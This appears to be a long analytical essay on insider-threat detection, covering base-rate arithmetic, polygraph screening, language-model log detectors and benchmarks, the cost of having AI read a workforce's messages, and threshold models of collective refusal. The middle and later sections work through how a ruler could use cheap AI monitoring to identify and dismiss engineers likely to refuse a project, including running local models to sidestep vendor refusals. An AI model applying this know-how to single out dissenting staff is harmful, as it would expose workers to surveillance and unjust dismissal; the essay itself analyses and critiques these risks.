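Suppose that 400 of the 4 million people with security clearances, or one in 10,000, are real threats. (Nobody knows the true number.) A program checks everybody once, flagging 90 percent of the threats and wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else.

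The program therefore flags 360 of the 400 threats. It also flags 1 percent of the 3,999,600 harmless people, or 39,996. Of the 40,356 alerts, 360 are correct, or 0.9 percent.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of numbers:

P(threat, given an alert) = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. With b = 0.0001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the probability that a flagged person is a threat is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999), or about 0.009. The 1 percent false positive rate is the share of harmless people who are flagged, and there are nearly 10,000 harmless people for every threat, so it does not mean that a flagged person is 99 percent likely to be guilty.

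The alert is still evidence. Before it, the odds that a given person was a threat were 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies those odds by d/f, which is 90, and raises them to about 1 to 111. That might justify taking a closer look at someone, but not suspending them.

Even if the program found all 400 threats, the share of correct alerts would rise only to 1 percent. Cutting false positives helps much more, but for half the alerts to be correct, the program could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 11,000.

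If a second, equally accurate check were run on the 40,356 people and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would leave 324 threats and 400 harmless people, raising the share of correct alerts to 45 percent. This is the best argument for combining several kinds of evidence, as insider-threat hubs do. In practice, the mistakes are often not independent. An engineer with a deadline may open far more files than usual, log in at 2 a.m. and email large attachments, setting off three alerts for one innocent reason.

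### The polygraph calculation

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government of the evidence on lie detectors, worked through a similar case. In this hypothetical example, 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, all take a polygraph test with an "accuracy index" of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The council thought no polygraph could reach 0.90 in screening staff.

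The agency then has to choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. If it sets the threshold to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 loyal employees fail too. If it raises the threshold to protect loyal employees, only 39 of them fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The council called this "an unacceptable choice" and concluded that the test was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on.

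It also applied the same imaginary test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Depending on the threshold, 83 to 98 percent of the suspects who failed would be guilty, while 0.5 to 5 percent of the employees who failed would be spies. The base rate made more difference than the threshold or the test's accuracy across the whole range the council examined.

Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a better test for the people who come up positive. The council pointed out that the polygraph has no such second test. It advised agencies that used polygraph screening at all to treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. Software that flags insider threats has the same weakness, since the follow-up is an analyst's inquiry into the flagged person's work and life.

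Inaccurate screening can still have some use for an employer. The council thought polygraphs could deter misconduct and draw out confessions as long as people believed they worked, whether or not they did. It also warned that innocent staff might become less productive or resign, and that others might never apply.

### How detectors read a log

The simplest detectors compare today's count with an average, as in the earlier example of an engineer who opens 90 files instead of 40. Other statistical methods analyze many counts together. One popular method, Isolation Forest, repeatedly splits the records at random and counts the splits needed to isolate each one. Unusual records tend to need fewer splits, so they get higher scores.

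Language models can read logs that have been converted to text. *DMFI*, a detector from 2025, condenses a day's records into sentences such as "During working hours, login at Self-PC, and then accessed multiple websites". A model can also read the emails and web pages themselves, which a program that only counts emails cannot do.

Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained a model on the daily logs of workers with no recorded misuse and then measured how poorly it predicted new logs. The model goes through a day's log in order and assigns a probability p to each piece based on the ones before it. The day's score is the average of −log(p) over all the pieces. A piece given a probability of 50 percent has a value of 0.7, and one given 1 percent has a value of 4.6. A high score means only that the model predicted the day's log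 poorly.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DMFI*, instead trained their models on examples labelled "normal" or "abnormal", so the method needs known cases of wrongdoing to learn from. One pair of models analyses the content of emails and web pages, and another analyses the condensed account of what the person did. In each pair, one model learned from normal days and the other from abnormal ones, and the score depends on the gap between their outputs. A small network then combines the scores into a final classification.

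The approach that needs the least preparation is to give a general-purpose model the logs and instruct it to identify employees who look dangerous. This requires no additional training, and the model can output an explanation in ordinary language.

### Tests on employees who do not exist

Most of these studies rely on CERT, a collection of simulated logs named after the group at Carnegie Mellon University that produced it. A program generated the work activity of imaginary employees, and its designers wrote scripts for the ones who turn malicious. Some papers wrongly describe the data as real. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, call CERT "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset", and Song and Zheng (2025), in *INSIGHT-LLM*, call two versions of it "real-world datasets".

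Researchers use it because companies rarely release their staff's logs, and few companies have enough confirmed insiders for a test. Most of the studies use version r4.2, which covers 1,000 imaginary employees over about a year and a half. Seventy of the employees are insiders, and about 7,300 of the 32.8 million recorded activities are malicious.

Those 70 insiders follow obvious scripts. Some start logging in after hours, plug in removable drives, upload data to WikiLeaks and resign. Others look for jobs with competitors and copy far more than usual onto thumb drives before they leave. The rest are disgruntled administrators who install software on a supervisor's computer to steal passwords, then use the passwords to cause a panic.

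With 70 insiders in 1,000, the base rate is 7 percent, or 700 times the rate in the example of 4 million people. The CERT data may also be too easy. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) cites a comparison in which existing detectors averaged 0.99 on CERT but only 0.83 on ChimeraLog, a newer simulated dataset. On this scale, 1 means no missed threats and no false alerts.

The results for *DMFI* show how much the mix of cases matters. Kong and colleagues trained on 70 percent of the data and tested on the rest, with no employee in both parts. On r4.2, their system detected 92.9 percent of the abnormal sessions (a session is one person's activity on one day) and wrongly flagged 0.9 percent of the normal ones. Both rates are close to those in the worked example. They report that 95.3 percent of the flagged sessions were abnormal.

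That last figure depends on the test data, in which about one session in five was abnormal. If one session in 10,000 were abnormal and the software's error rates stayed the same, about 1 percent of its alerts would be correct, by Bayes' rule.

Some work goes beyond simulations. Kausar and colleagues mention a system called RedChronos that reads logs for corporate security teams at production scale. Angdembay also used real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory and logs from 24 participants in a competition that rewarded misbehavior, but used them to test explanations of alerts, not to measure how many insiders a detector catches.

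### Errors per event, per day and per person

Kong and colleagues measure their 0.9 percent false positive rate per session, so it applies again every day. Over 250 working days, a harmless employee would average a little more than two false alerts. If the errors fell at random, about 90 percent of harmless employees would get at least one in a year. But the errors would probably cluster on people with unusual jobs or habits, so fewer people would be flagged, each of them more often.

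The worked example assumed that software wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless people in total. A program that checks everyone each working day would need a daily false positive rate of about one in 25,000 to match that over a year. The rate for *DMFI* is more than 200 times higher.

Kausar and colleagues' system raises a confirmed alert only when a person's risk score passes a threshold and at least two kinds of evidence agree. They first tested it on their own simulation of 42 staff, 8 of them malicious. Compared with a simpler version of the system, this rule cut false confirmed alerts from 33.7 per run to 0.2. But it also found fewer of the malicious staff (84 percent instead of 95) and took more than twice as long to find them.

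They then tested the system on part of CERT r4.2, covering 252 people over 501 days. It produced 6.32 false positives a day, down from 79.72 with the simpler version. A security office may be able to handle six a day for 252 people, but the same rate across 4 million people would produce about 100,000 false alerts a day.

The system looks less accurate when the results are counted by person instead of by day. It identified 81.4 percent of the insiders, and 57.6 percent of the people it flagged were insiders. These percentages imply that it flagged 57 insiders and 42 harmless people. Since the group had 182 harmless people, the system wrongly flagged about 23 percent of them at some point, although its false positive rate per person per day was only about 4 percent. At the same per-person rates, a system monitoring 4 million people would flag more than 900,000 harmless people and find 326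 of the 400 threats.

Individual activities are an even smaller unit, and Song and Zheng report that *INSIGHT-LLM* wrongly flags 4.8 percent of them on r4.2. With 32.8 million activities, that would be about 1.6 million false alerts against about 7,000 true ones. They also report that 96 percent of alerts are correct. The two figures can't both describe the raw stream of activity, so at least one must come from a different mix of cases or a different way of averaging.

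Ranking these systems by their headline numbers is a mistake, because a rate of 0.9 percent per day can be much worse for staff than 5 percent per person per year.

### Language models as analysts

*OrgForge-IT*, which Flynt released in March 2026, tests whether general-purpose models can do the analyst's job. It simulates 51 days at a company and produces chat messages, emails, login records and other logs. Ordinary software determines what happens, and language models only write the text, so the records never contradict each other. Of 2,904 records, 106 are signs of a threat.

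The main test includes two people to find, Jax and Tasha. Jax is malicious. He copies files over several days, compresses them and moves them out of the company. He also phones a colleague, Chris, and then logs in to Chris's account. Tasha is disgruntled. She writes passive-aggressive messages, logs in at odd hours and reads other departments' work tickets, but doesn't send anything out of the company.

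Each model first processed the logs in seven-day stretches and selected anyone with at least two warning signs. It then analyzed those people's full records and gave a verdict. All ten models correctly identified Jax and Tasha as threats. Eight also wrongly identified Chris as one, although his account showed two sessions on the same day from different kinds of device, one of them plainly his own. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified him as the victim.

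The models differed most in how many innocent people they flagged before anything had happened. Most flagged one of 48 innocent employees, Llama 4 Maverick flagged three, and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. Llama 3.3 70B still matched seven other models on the accuracy of its final verdicts, because its second look cleared nearly everyone it had wrongly flagged. Flynt described it as "a review system" rather than a detection system.

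Stronger models have appeared since March, and capability seems to help, since Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the two smaller Claude models, which both flagged Chris. But one false alert in 48 is still a rate of about 2 percent. That rate is harmless in a small firm with two guilty people, but among 4 million people, 400 of them guilty, a single pass would produce more than 80,000 false alerts.

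An earlier, simpler test shows the same effect on a small scale. Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, gave two models 385 invented log lines, 4 of which showed an insider threat. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o both found all four on each of three attempts, but Sonnet also flagged 35 to 42 harmless lines each time, and GPT-4o flagged 165 to 174. On average, 9.4 percent of Sonnet's alerts and 2.3 percent of GPT-4o's were correct.

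Sonnet classified about 90 percent of all lines correctly. A program that called every line harmless would have scored 99 percent, so accuracy is a poor measure when threats are rare. When Gelman and colleagues supplied 385 lines containing no threats, Sonnet flagged 45 and GPT-4o flagged 177.

### When a flag reflects who someone is

In a November 2026 study, Angdembay examined what an alert is based on. In the CERT logs, each day's record begins with details about the employee, such as their place in the organisation and simulated personality scores. The usual method scores how well the model predicts the whole text, including those details.

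Using the same predictions, Angdembay split the score into a part based on personal details and a part based on behaviour, then checked how often an insider's bad day scored higher than one of that insider's ordinary days. Guessing would get this right half the time. The full score got it right 68 percent of the time, the personal details part 52 percent, and the behaviour part 85 percent. The personal details had added almost nothing but noise, and leaving them out improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders.

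The usual evaluation hides this problem because it compares bad days with everyone's ordinary days. More than 99 percent of those comparisons are between two different people, so a detector can score well by identifying unusual people, even if it can't tell their unusual days from their ordinary ones.

Employees' details still had some influence on the score after they were left out of it. When Angdembay replaced the details in a day's log with another employee's and changed nothing else, the trained model predicted the same actions less well. This did not happen before the model was trained on the company's logs. The difference may be fair, since a system administrator's day should look different from an accountant's. But it means that two people can do the same thing and get different scores, and that someone with an uncommon combination of job and personality may trigger alerts by doing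 ordinary work.

To explain to the engineer why such a system flagged them, an organisation could look inside the model for patterns that are more active on days of misuse. Angdembay found five such patterns and removed them. The model got worse at predicting behaviour, but the decline was no greater on days of misuse than on matched normal days, so the patterns were not specific to wrongdoing. Such tests are also fragile. In 33 of 34 runs, across seven language models, a fairly small change to the comparison, chosen by someone who already knew the result, removed at least 58 percent of the effect. An organisation could therefore give a confident technical explanation for an alert that a slightly different test would not support.

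### The same arithmetic for refusal

Now suppose a manager wants to find engineers who would join a refusal. The project has 1,000 engineers, and 200 of them would join. The manager's software is as accurate as in the first example, so it flags 90 percent of the engineers who would join and 1 percent of those who wouldn't.

The software flags 180 of the 200 and 8 of the other 800, so almost 96 percent of the alerts are correct. An alert multiplies the odds by 90, just as it did for spies, but the odds now start at 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 9,999. The manager is in a similar position to the police in the polygraph calculation, where half of the suspects tested were guilty.

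Even poor software can find a common attitude more easily than it can find spies. Suppose the detector catches only 70 percent of the people who would join and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It produces 140 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so nearly two in three alerts are correct. The same detector would produce 280 correct alerts and about 400,000 false ones if it were looking for spies.

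The manager may not even need names. Someone who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them and estimate how many people hold a view:

share who would join = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

The poor detector flags 22 percent of the engineers, and (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) gives the correct figure of 20 percent. A manager could use this calculation to identify the most disaffected teams and still be wrong about many of the people in them.

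The advantage is smaller early on, when doubters are few and the base rate is therefore low. The fear described at the start was that a ruler would remove them at this stage. The table uses the better detector throughout.

| Population | People sought | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million clearance holders | 400 threats | 360 | 39,996 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 engineers | 10 would refuse | 9 | 10 | 48% |
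| 1,000 engineers | 50 would refuse | 45 | 10 | 83% |
| 1,000 engineers | 200 would refuse | 180 | 8 | 96% |

With only ten doubters in the building, about half the alerts are wrong, but the software flags just 19 people, few enough for a manager to talk to each of them. The size of the group therefore matters as well as the base rate. Looking for ten doubters in one building is far more practical than looking for 400 spies in a country's entire cleared workforce.

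### Why the refusal figures are hypothetical

The 90 percent and 1 percent figures are assumptions carried over from the example about spies, not results from a test of software that looks for people who would refuse.

None of the detector studies described here tried to predict resignation, dissent or organising. *OrgForge-IT* comes closest, because Tasha's souring tone is one of the signs that the models had to recognise, and all ten did. But she was a single scripted character, a language model wrote her messages to sound resentful, and her odd hours and snooping gave the models other reasons to flag her. The benchmark also counts calling her suspicious or a likely threat as correct, although she took nothing. A company that chose its software by this score would be favouring software that reports resentful staff.

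In *INSIGHT-LLM*, one component analyzes the emotional tone of messages and another analyzes content. Removing the tone component lowered the reported share of correct alerts only from 96.3 to 94.1 percent, while removing the content component lowered it to 67.5 percent. The software relied on tone more heavily for the disgruntled administrators than for the other insiders, but this is weak evidence about dissent because those administrators were saboteurs in a scripted scenario.

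To measure how accurately software predicts refusal, an evaluator would need messages from many employees and a record of who later refused. Such records are scarce because refusals are rare and each has its own cause. A company that had already faced a petition could use the list of signers. A general-purpose model could read messages without any examples, but its error rates would be unknown.

A program trained in one workplace may also fail in another. Kausar and colleagues trained a program to recognise phishing in emails from the energy company Enron, then tested it on 2,000 invented emails from a facilities operation. It flagged none of them. When they loosened its threshold to suit the new emails, it flagged 94 percent, including most of the harmless ones. It worked well only after they retrained it on labelled examples from the new setting, which were generated from templates. A program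 trained to detect dissent during a pay dispute might do equally badly with engineers who objected to a weapon.

People also choose their words when they think somebody is reading. In *OrgForge-IT*, Jax deliberately kept his messages neutral, and two of the ten models detected no change in his tone. Suppose that half of the 200 engineers who would refuse never mention it at work. The software would still flag about 90 of the 100 who do talk, so their colleagues' caution would do little to protect them. It would also flag a handful of others. More than 90 percent of its alerts would still be correct, but it would miss over half of the refusers.

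The hardest problem is that software detects attitudes, while a manager who fears a refusal cares about actions. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 engineers disliked the project but only 200 would refuse to work on it. A detector of dislike with the same error rates would flag 366 people, of whom about 180 would join a refusal. Most of the other 186 would complain but still do the work. If they wrote the same things as the refusers, no improvement in analyzing messages would separate the two groups. The engineers themselves may not know whether they would refuse until someone asks them to sign.

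## What constant monitoring costs, and which costs AI lowers

Software that can't tell an engineer who would refuse from one who only complains might still be worth running if it were cheap enough. Monitoring a workforce has six costs: collecting information, storing it, initially reviewing it, investigating anything suspicious, deciding what to do about the person, and the harm to work and recruitment. AI has made the initial review very cheap. It lowers the costs of investigating and deciding by less, and does little to reduce the other three.

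### The price of vetting one person

DCSA (2025) set its fiscal 2027 prices for other agencies at $3,230 for a Top Secret reinvestigation and $6.95 a month, or $83.40 a year, for continuous vetting. The Defense Department pays more because its prices include adjudication. Dividing the price of a reinvestigation by the number of years that used to pass between reinvestigations gives a yearly cost to compare with that of continuous vetting.

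| Clearance and customer | Reinvestigation | Old interval | Reinvestigation, per year | Continuous vetting, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret, other agencies | $3,230 | 5 years | $646 | $83.40 |
| Secret, other agencies | $410 | 10 years | $41 | $83.40 |
| Top Secret, Defense Department | $3,580 | 5 years | $716 | $94.80 |
| Secret, Defense Department | $690 | 10 years | $69 | $94.80 |

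Continuous vetting is much cheaper than the old system for Top Secret holders but more expensive for Secret holders, because the old system required labour-intensive interviews in Top Secret cases. In DCSA's catalogue, a credit check costs $12, an interview with someone who knows the clearance holder costs $424, and a full interview with the holder costs $1,139. Continuous vetting saves money mainly by leaving out routine interviews, which doesn't require AI.

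At these prices, reinvestigating 1.4 million Top Secret holders and 2.8 million others on the old schedule would cost about $1 billion a year, compared with about $350 million for continuous vetting. The real saving must be smaller, because agencies had fallen far behind the old schedule and were not paying for all those reinvestigations.

DCSA's own claims about savings are vaguer. When DCSA (2022) cut its investigation prices by 5 percent, its director credited reform with "cost savings for customers across government". He repeated the claim when the agency cut prices by 18 percent for fiscal 2024, according to Federal News Network's *DCSA cuts background investigation rates again*. In December 2024, his successor told reporters that enrolling four million people showed some of the possible "cost avoidance", but Defense One reported no figure.

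The price of a Top Secret reinvestigation fell from $3,065 in fiscal 2018 to $2,430 in 2024, then rose to $3,230 in 2026, according to DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources*. The 2026 price is still lower than the 2018 price after inflation, but the 2024 dip is poor evidence of efficiency. DCSA explained in a notice, reposted in NIH's *For Administrators*, that its earlier low prices were a way to return cash to customers and reduce its reserves. GAO had found in 2023 that the agency miscalculated how much cash it needed to hold. Without that error, it could have saved customers hundreds of millions of dollars.

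### Collection and storage

AI does little to lower the cost of collecting typed messages or official records, because monitoring software already copies the messages and the records are already computerised. It does lower the cost of transcribing recorded meetings and calls, which typists once had to do and software now does for very little money.

Connecting databases is harder. NBIS, the government's vetting system, is still unfinished after ten years. Overbaugh (2026), DCSA's acting director in February 2026, blamed the delays on poor leadership and an agency "identity crisis" in *An Update on DOD's Struggling Background Check System*. If that is right, AI that writes code would fix only part of the problem.

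Storage was cheap before language models existed. Suppose a project's 5,000 engineers each produce 20,000 words a day. At about six bytes a word, a year of their text takes up 150 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Capturing a 200-kilobyte image of each engineer's screen every ten seconds would add up to about 720 terabytes in a year. At two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping all the images would cost about $14,000 a month by the end of the year.

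AI doesn't reduce that bill, but it gives an employer more reason to pay it, because a model can search engineers' old messages for something nobody was looking for at the time. A large store of data is also worth stealing. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people.

### How many people the Stasi needed

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, is the usual benchmark for surveillance by humans. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and, by most estimates, 170,000 to 190,000 informers in a country of about 16.4 million. That is one staff member for every 180 people and one informer for about every 90.

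At the same density, the project with 5,000 engineers would have 28 full-time officers and about 55 informers, too few to read everything the engineers wrote. The Stasi opened letters and tapped telephones on a huge scale, but it could not read everything written in the whole country either. It had to decide whom to watch closely, often based on what an informer said.

The ratio is only a rough guide to the cost of watching people, because many of the Stasi's staff guarded buildings, checked passports or spied abroad. Its informers also heard things in kitchens, churches and bars that workplace software would not pick up. A language model can do the work of the officer who reads the letters, but it can replace an informer only where people type or a microphone is running.

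### Reading 100 million words a day

The 5,000 engineers produce 100 million words a day. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 6,700 hours, which is a day's work for roughly 830 full-time readers, or one for every six engineers. At $60,000 each, the readers would cost about $50 million a year. Some of them might also sympathise with what they read, or leak it.

Twenty thousand words is a deliberately high figure. Someone typing 40 words a minute would need more than eight hours to type that much, so the figure has to include code, documents and meeting transcripts as well as chat.

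Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies charge by the million tokens. At 1.35 tokens a word, the day's text comes to 135 million tokens. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's list price for input was $1 per million tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and $5 for Claude Opus 4.5, a large one. Reading everything once would therefore cost $135 a day with Haiku or $675 with Opus. Over 250 working days, that is about $34,000 or $169,000, which works out to about $7 or $34 per engineer. Both per-engineer figures are well below the $83.40 that DCSA charges for a year of record checks.

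A model would probably have to read each message more than once. "I don't think we should be doing this" could refer to a weapon or a lunch order, so the model may need the preceding days' messages to interpret it. A manager might also want separate passes, such as one for leaks, one for dissent and one to check the results.

| What the model reads each working day | Tokens a day | Small model, per year | Large model, per year |
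|---|---|---|---|
| That day's text, once | 135 million | $34,000 | $169,000 |
| That day's text, three times | 405 million | $101,000 | $506,000 |
| The last seven days' text, once | 945 million | $236,000 | $1.2 million |
| The last seven days' text, three times | 2.8 billion | $709,000 | $3.5 million |

Seven days of one engineer's text is about 189,000 tokens, just under either model's limit of 200,000 tokens at once. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning about each engineer every day would add about a third to the cost of reading the day's text once.

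Even the highest AI estimate in the table is about a fourteenth of the cost of the human readers. A buyer could spend much less by having the model keep a short summary of each person's past messages instead of rereading them, or by accepting slower answers for the half-price rate AI companies offer on large batches. Prices for a given level of ability have tended to fall quickly, so 2025 rates probably overstate the cost of the same reading a year later.

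An AI company might refuse to sell its models for this purpose, but the employer could run a freely downloadable model on its own machines. Reading 135 million tokens in 24 hours means reading about 1,600 a second, which a single modern AI server can do with a mid-sized model.

An employer with a language model can read everyone's messages before choosing its targets, rather than choosing them first, as the Stasi did when it read people's mail. The engineers can therefore no longer count on there being too many messages to read.

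### Alerts that people have to follow up

Reading is useful to an employer only if somebody acts on the results. One detector described earlier wrongly flagged 0.9 percent of normal days, which would mean about 45 false alerts a day for 5,000 engineers. If an analyst spent an hour on each, the project would need six analysts. At $100,000 each, they would cost $600,000 a year, nearly 18 times the cost of the cheapest reading in the table.

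Some alerts would take more than an hour. At DCSA's prices, opening a follow-up investigation, interviewing the engineer and speaking to two acquaintances would cost $2,077. Doing that for one false alert in ten would cost $2.3 million a year.

DCSA has run into this problem. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), the number of continuous vetting alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. The higher figure is more than three times the 7,600 focused investigations that Overbaugh reported for all of fiscal 2025, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same kind of case.

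The alerts, along with a surge of new requests from the military and other agencies, helped push DCSA's total inventory of pending investigations from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000. The Performance Accountability Council's main report for the same quarter, the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), puts the total at only 121,000. Neither document explains the difference of about 31,000 cases. Its size suggests that one total may leave out the alert investigations, but that is a guess.

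Despite the backlog, the average time for the fastest 90 percent of DCSA's initial investigations for the most sensitive jobs fell from 90 days to 67 over the quarter. The council warned that the growing backlog could reverse this.

Most alerts never lead to an investigation. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in one quarter and rated 92 percent of them low-risk, according to figures reported by Jamison. At ten minutes each, sorting 500,000 alerts would keep about 170 people busy for the quarter. The department's average review time was 13 days.

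AI could do much of that sorting. A stronger model can recheck each alert for a few cents, and in the *OrgForge-IT* test, rechecking cleared most of one model's false alerts. Models can also gather documents and draft interview questions. They are less useful for facts that nobody has written down, such as why an engineer missed a loan payment or what a joke meant. Somebody has to ask the person involved, and DCSA has had difficulty even contacting some of the people who set off its alerts.

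### What AI now does in background checks

DCSA plans to use AI mostly to speed up its own staff's work. In June 2026 one of its officials said the agency was trying to have AI make "these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The official was describing what AI could do for parts of the process, although the headline implies that it has already cut the time to hours. National Defense Magazine's *Law Firm Skeptical AI Can Help Speed Up Security Clearances* also describes AI use as a proposal. The firm, Tully Rinckey, handles clearance cases and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

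In a strategic plan published the same month, DCSA (2026) promised that "people will own every trust decision". Software would send cases to adjudicators according to risk and help them decide. The agency also set a target of at least ten AI projects in regular use by March 2027, with measurable savings in money or time.

Software already makes some favourable decisions, though, and DCSA is extending this. Overbaugh told Congress that some applicants for public-trust jobs would automatically go from initial vetting to a final determination, and that others would automatically receive interim Secret clearances while waiting for a full investigation. Both processes use fixed rules, which need no AI. An automatic determination is hard to reconcile with the promise that people own the decisions, unless "owning" a decision includes writing the rule behind it.

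These rules speed up approvals, but difficult cases still go to a person, so the possible savings on decisions are modest. Adjudication adds $350 to the Defense Department's price for a Top Secret reinvestigation, about a tenth of the total. It adds $280 for a Secret reinvestigation, about two-fifths of the total, so automatic approval could save a larger share there.

### Harm to work and recruitment

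The effects of monitoring on staff don't appear on any invoice, but even small ones are expensive when the staff are skilled. Suppose each of the 5,000 engineers loses five minutes a day to rewording messages or walking down the corridor to avoid typing something. Together they lose about 417 hours a day, the working time of 52 engineers. At $200,000 per engineer per year, that costs more than $10 million a year, about three times as much as the most expensive reading in the table.

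Monitoring could also make engineers harder to recruit and keep. If an extra one percent left each year because of it, the project would have to replace 50 more people. At $200,000 each in hiring costs and lost work, that would add $10 million a year. This risk is especially high for AI companies because their engineers can easily move to rivals.

Both examples rest on assumed numbers, and the true effect could be close to zero. Many people already accept that their employer can read their work email, and some may mind less if a program reads it than if a colleague does. But cheaper software does not reduce these losses, and might increase them if staff know that every message is now read.

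### A ruler who does not mind punishing the innocent

Much of the follow-up is done for the sake of fairness. Investigators confirm an arrest and ask for an explanation because the rules require it, and because an innocent person could otherwise lose a career. A ruler who didn't care about fairness could skip the investigation and act on the alert alone.

A single sweep would be affordable. Suppose that 50 of the 5,000 engineers would organise a refusal, and that software flags 90 percent of them and one percent of everyone else. The ruler dismisses 45 organisers and about 50 innocent engineers, less than 2 percent of the staff in total. Replacing all 95 at $200,000 each would cost $19 million, which might seem cheap to a ruler who feared losing control of the project.

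The same indifference does much more damage when monitoring is constant. If the ruler repeated the sweep every month and the errors fell at random, about 560 innocent engineers would lose their jobs in a year. With daily checks, dismissing anyone who triggered an alert could remove most of the innocent staff within a year, and no project could run that way.

The ruler can get around this by ranking people instead of acting on every alert. If he dismissed the 20 engineers with the highest scores each quarter, he would lose 80 people a year, however many alerts the software produced. The scores would only have to put many of the likely organisers near the top. The ruler could also take milder measures, such as moving flagged engineers to different teams or cutting their access to a shared channel. He would lose less than by dismissing them and could reverse the measures more easily, so mistakes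 would matter less.

Even a ruler with no interest in fairness would find some investigation useful. A list of discontented people doesn't show who is persuading the others, whether they have a plan or who outside the project is helping them. The Stasi didn't need to satisfy an independent court, yet it spent years building files on people and their friends, partly to learn such things. A ruler would also want to check before removing anyone who is hard to replace. If the software flagged three of the five people who knew how to restart a system, dismissing them without checking could do as much damage as the refusal.

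## How collective refusal forms and what monitoring does to it

Removing a few engineers might end a refusal or barely slow it, depending on how the others decide whether to join. Social scientists have modelled these decisions since the 1970s, mainly to explain riots, strikes and revolutions.

### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number or share of other people who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. An employer can punish a lone striker much more easily than a thousand, so workers watch how many others have committed. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. Similarly, an engineer whose visa depends on the job would probably wait for more colleagues to act than one with savings and other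 offers would.

Suppose a project has 100 engineers. One of them will refuse to work on it even if nobody else does (a threshold of 0), one will refuse once one other person has, one will refuse once two others have, and so on up to 99. The first engineer refuses, which leads the second to refuse, then the third, until all 100 have refused. If a manager transfers the first engineer beforehand, nobody refuses, although the other 99 dislike the project as much as they did before.

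A group can be much sturdier than this. In a second group of 100, ten engineers have a threshold of 0 and the other 90 have thresholds running from 5 to 94. If the manager removes five of the ten first movers, the other five are just enough to bring in the engineer with a threshold of 5, who brings in the next, and so on until all 95 remaining engineers refuse. If the manager removes six, only the other four first movers refuse.

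The process can be written as an equation:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Here r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r.

A small change in how widely thresholds vary can have a large effect, even when they follow an ordinary bell curve. Granovetter modeled a crowd of 100 people with an average threshold of 25 and varied only the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. He could find no sociological reason for the jump, which comes from the arithmetic alone.

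Chance also affects whether a riot forms. Suppose that a city's people have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent and that crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 percent of the crowds have nobody willing to start. Another 14 percent have one such person but nobody willing to go second. Over half of the crowds therefore produce no more than one rioter, even though they all come from the same population.

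A manager can't safely conclude that a calm workforce is content. No one can measure thresholds precisely enough to know which transfer would be decisive, because thresholds depend on personal ties as well as opinions. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person will join once half of a crowd of 100 has, and 48 have so far. But the person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. The weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so the person joins.

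### Hidden opinions

People with high thresholds may say nothing about their objections until others act. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used this to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed.

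Kuran called the cause "preference falsification", meaning that people publicly support something they privately dislike. In his model, a person gets two kinds of benefit from taking a side. One is the reward for being known as a supporter, which grows as the side gets bigger. The other is the satisfaction of being honest. The person sides with the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

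S is the share of people expected to support the opposition, and x measures how strongly this person privately favours it, from 0 to 1. F is the reward for publicly supporting the opposition, f is the reward for publicly supporting the government, and N is the value of honesty. (This F is different from the one in Granovetter's equation.) As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so people with weaker objections begin to switch. The model leaves out any hope of changing the outcome, because one person among millions has almost no effect on it. That assumption fits a country better than a team of 20 engineers.

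Monitoring could make this problem worse for a ruler who relies on it. If engineers think software scans their messages, more of them will write approvingly about a project they dislike. Even with a complete record of those messages, the ruler would have a poor idea of what the engineers would do if ten colleagues stopped work. Kuran's theory therefore suggests that heavy monitoring would lead to fewer refusals, but also to less warning of the ones that happen.

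### Common knowledge

Two engineers can both object to a project, and suspect each other of objecting, without either daring to act. Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that people in this position need common knowledge to act. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

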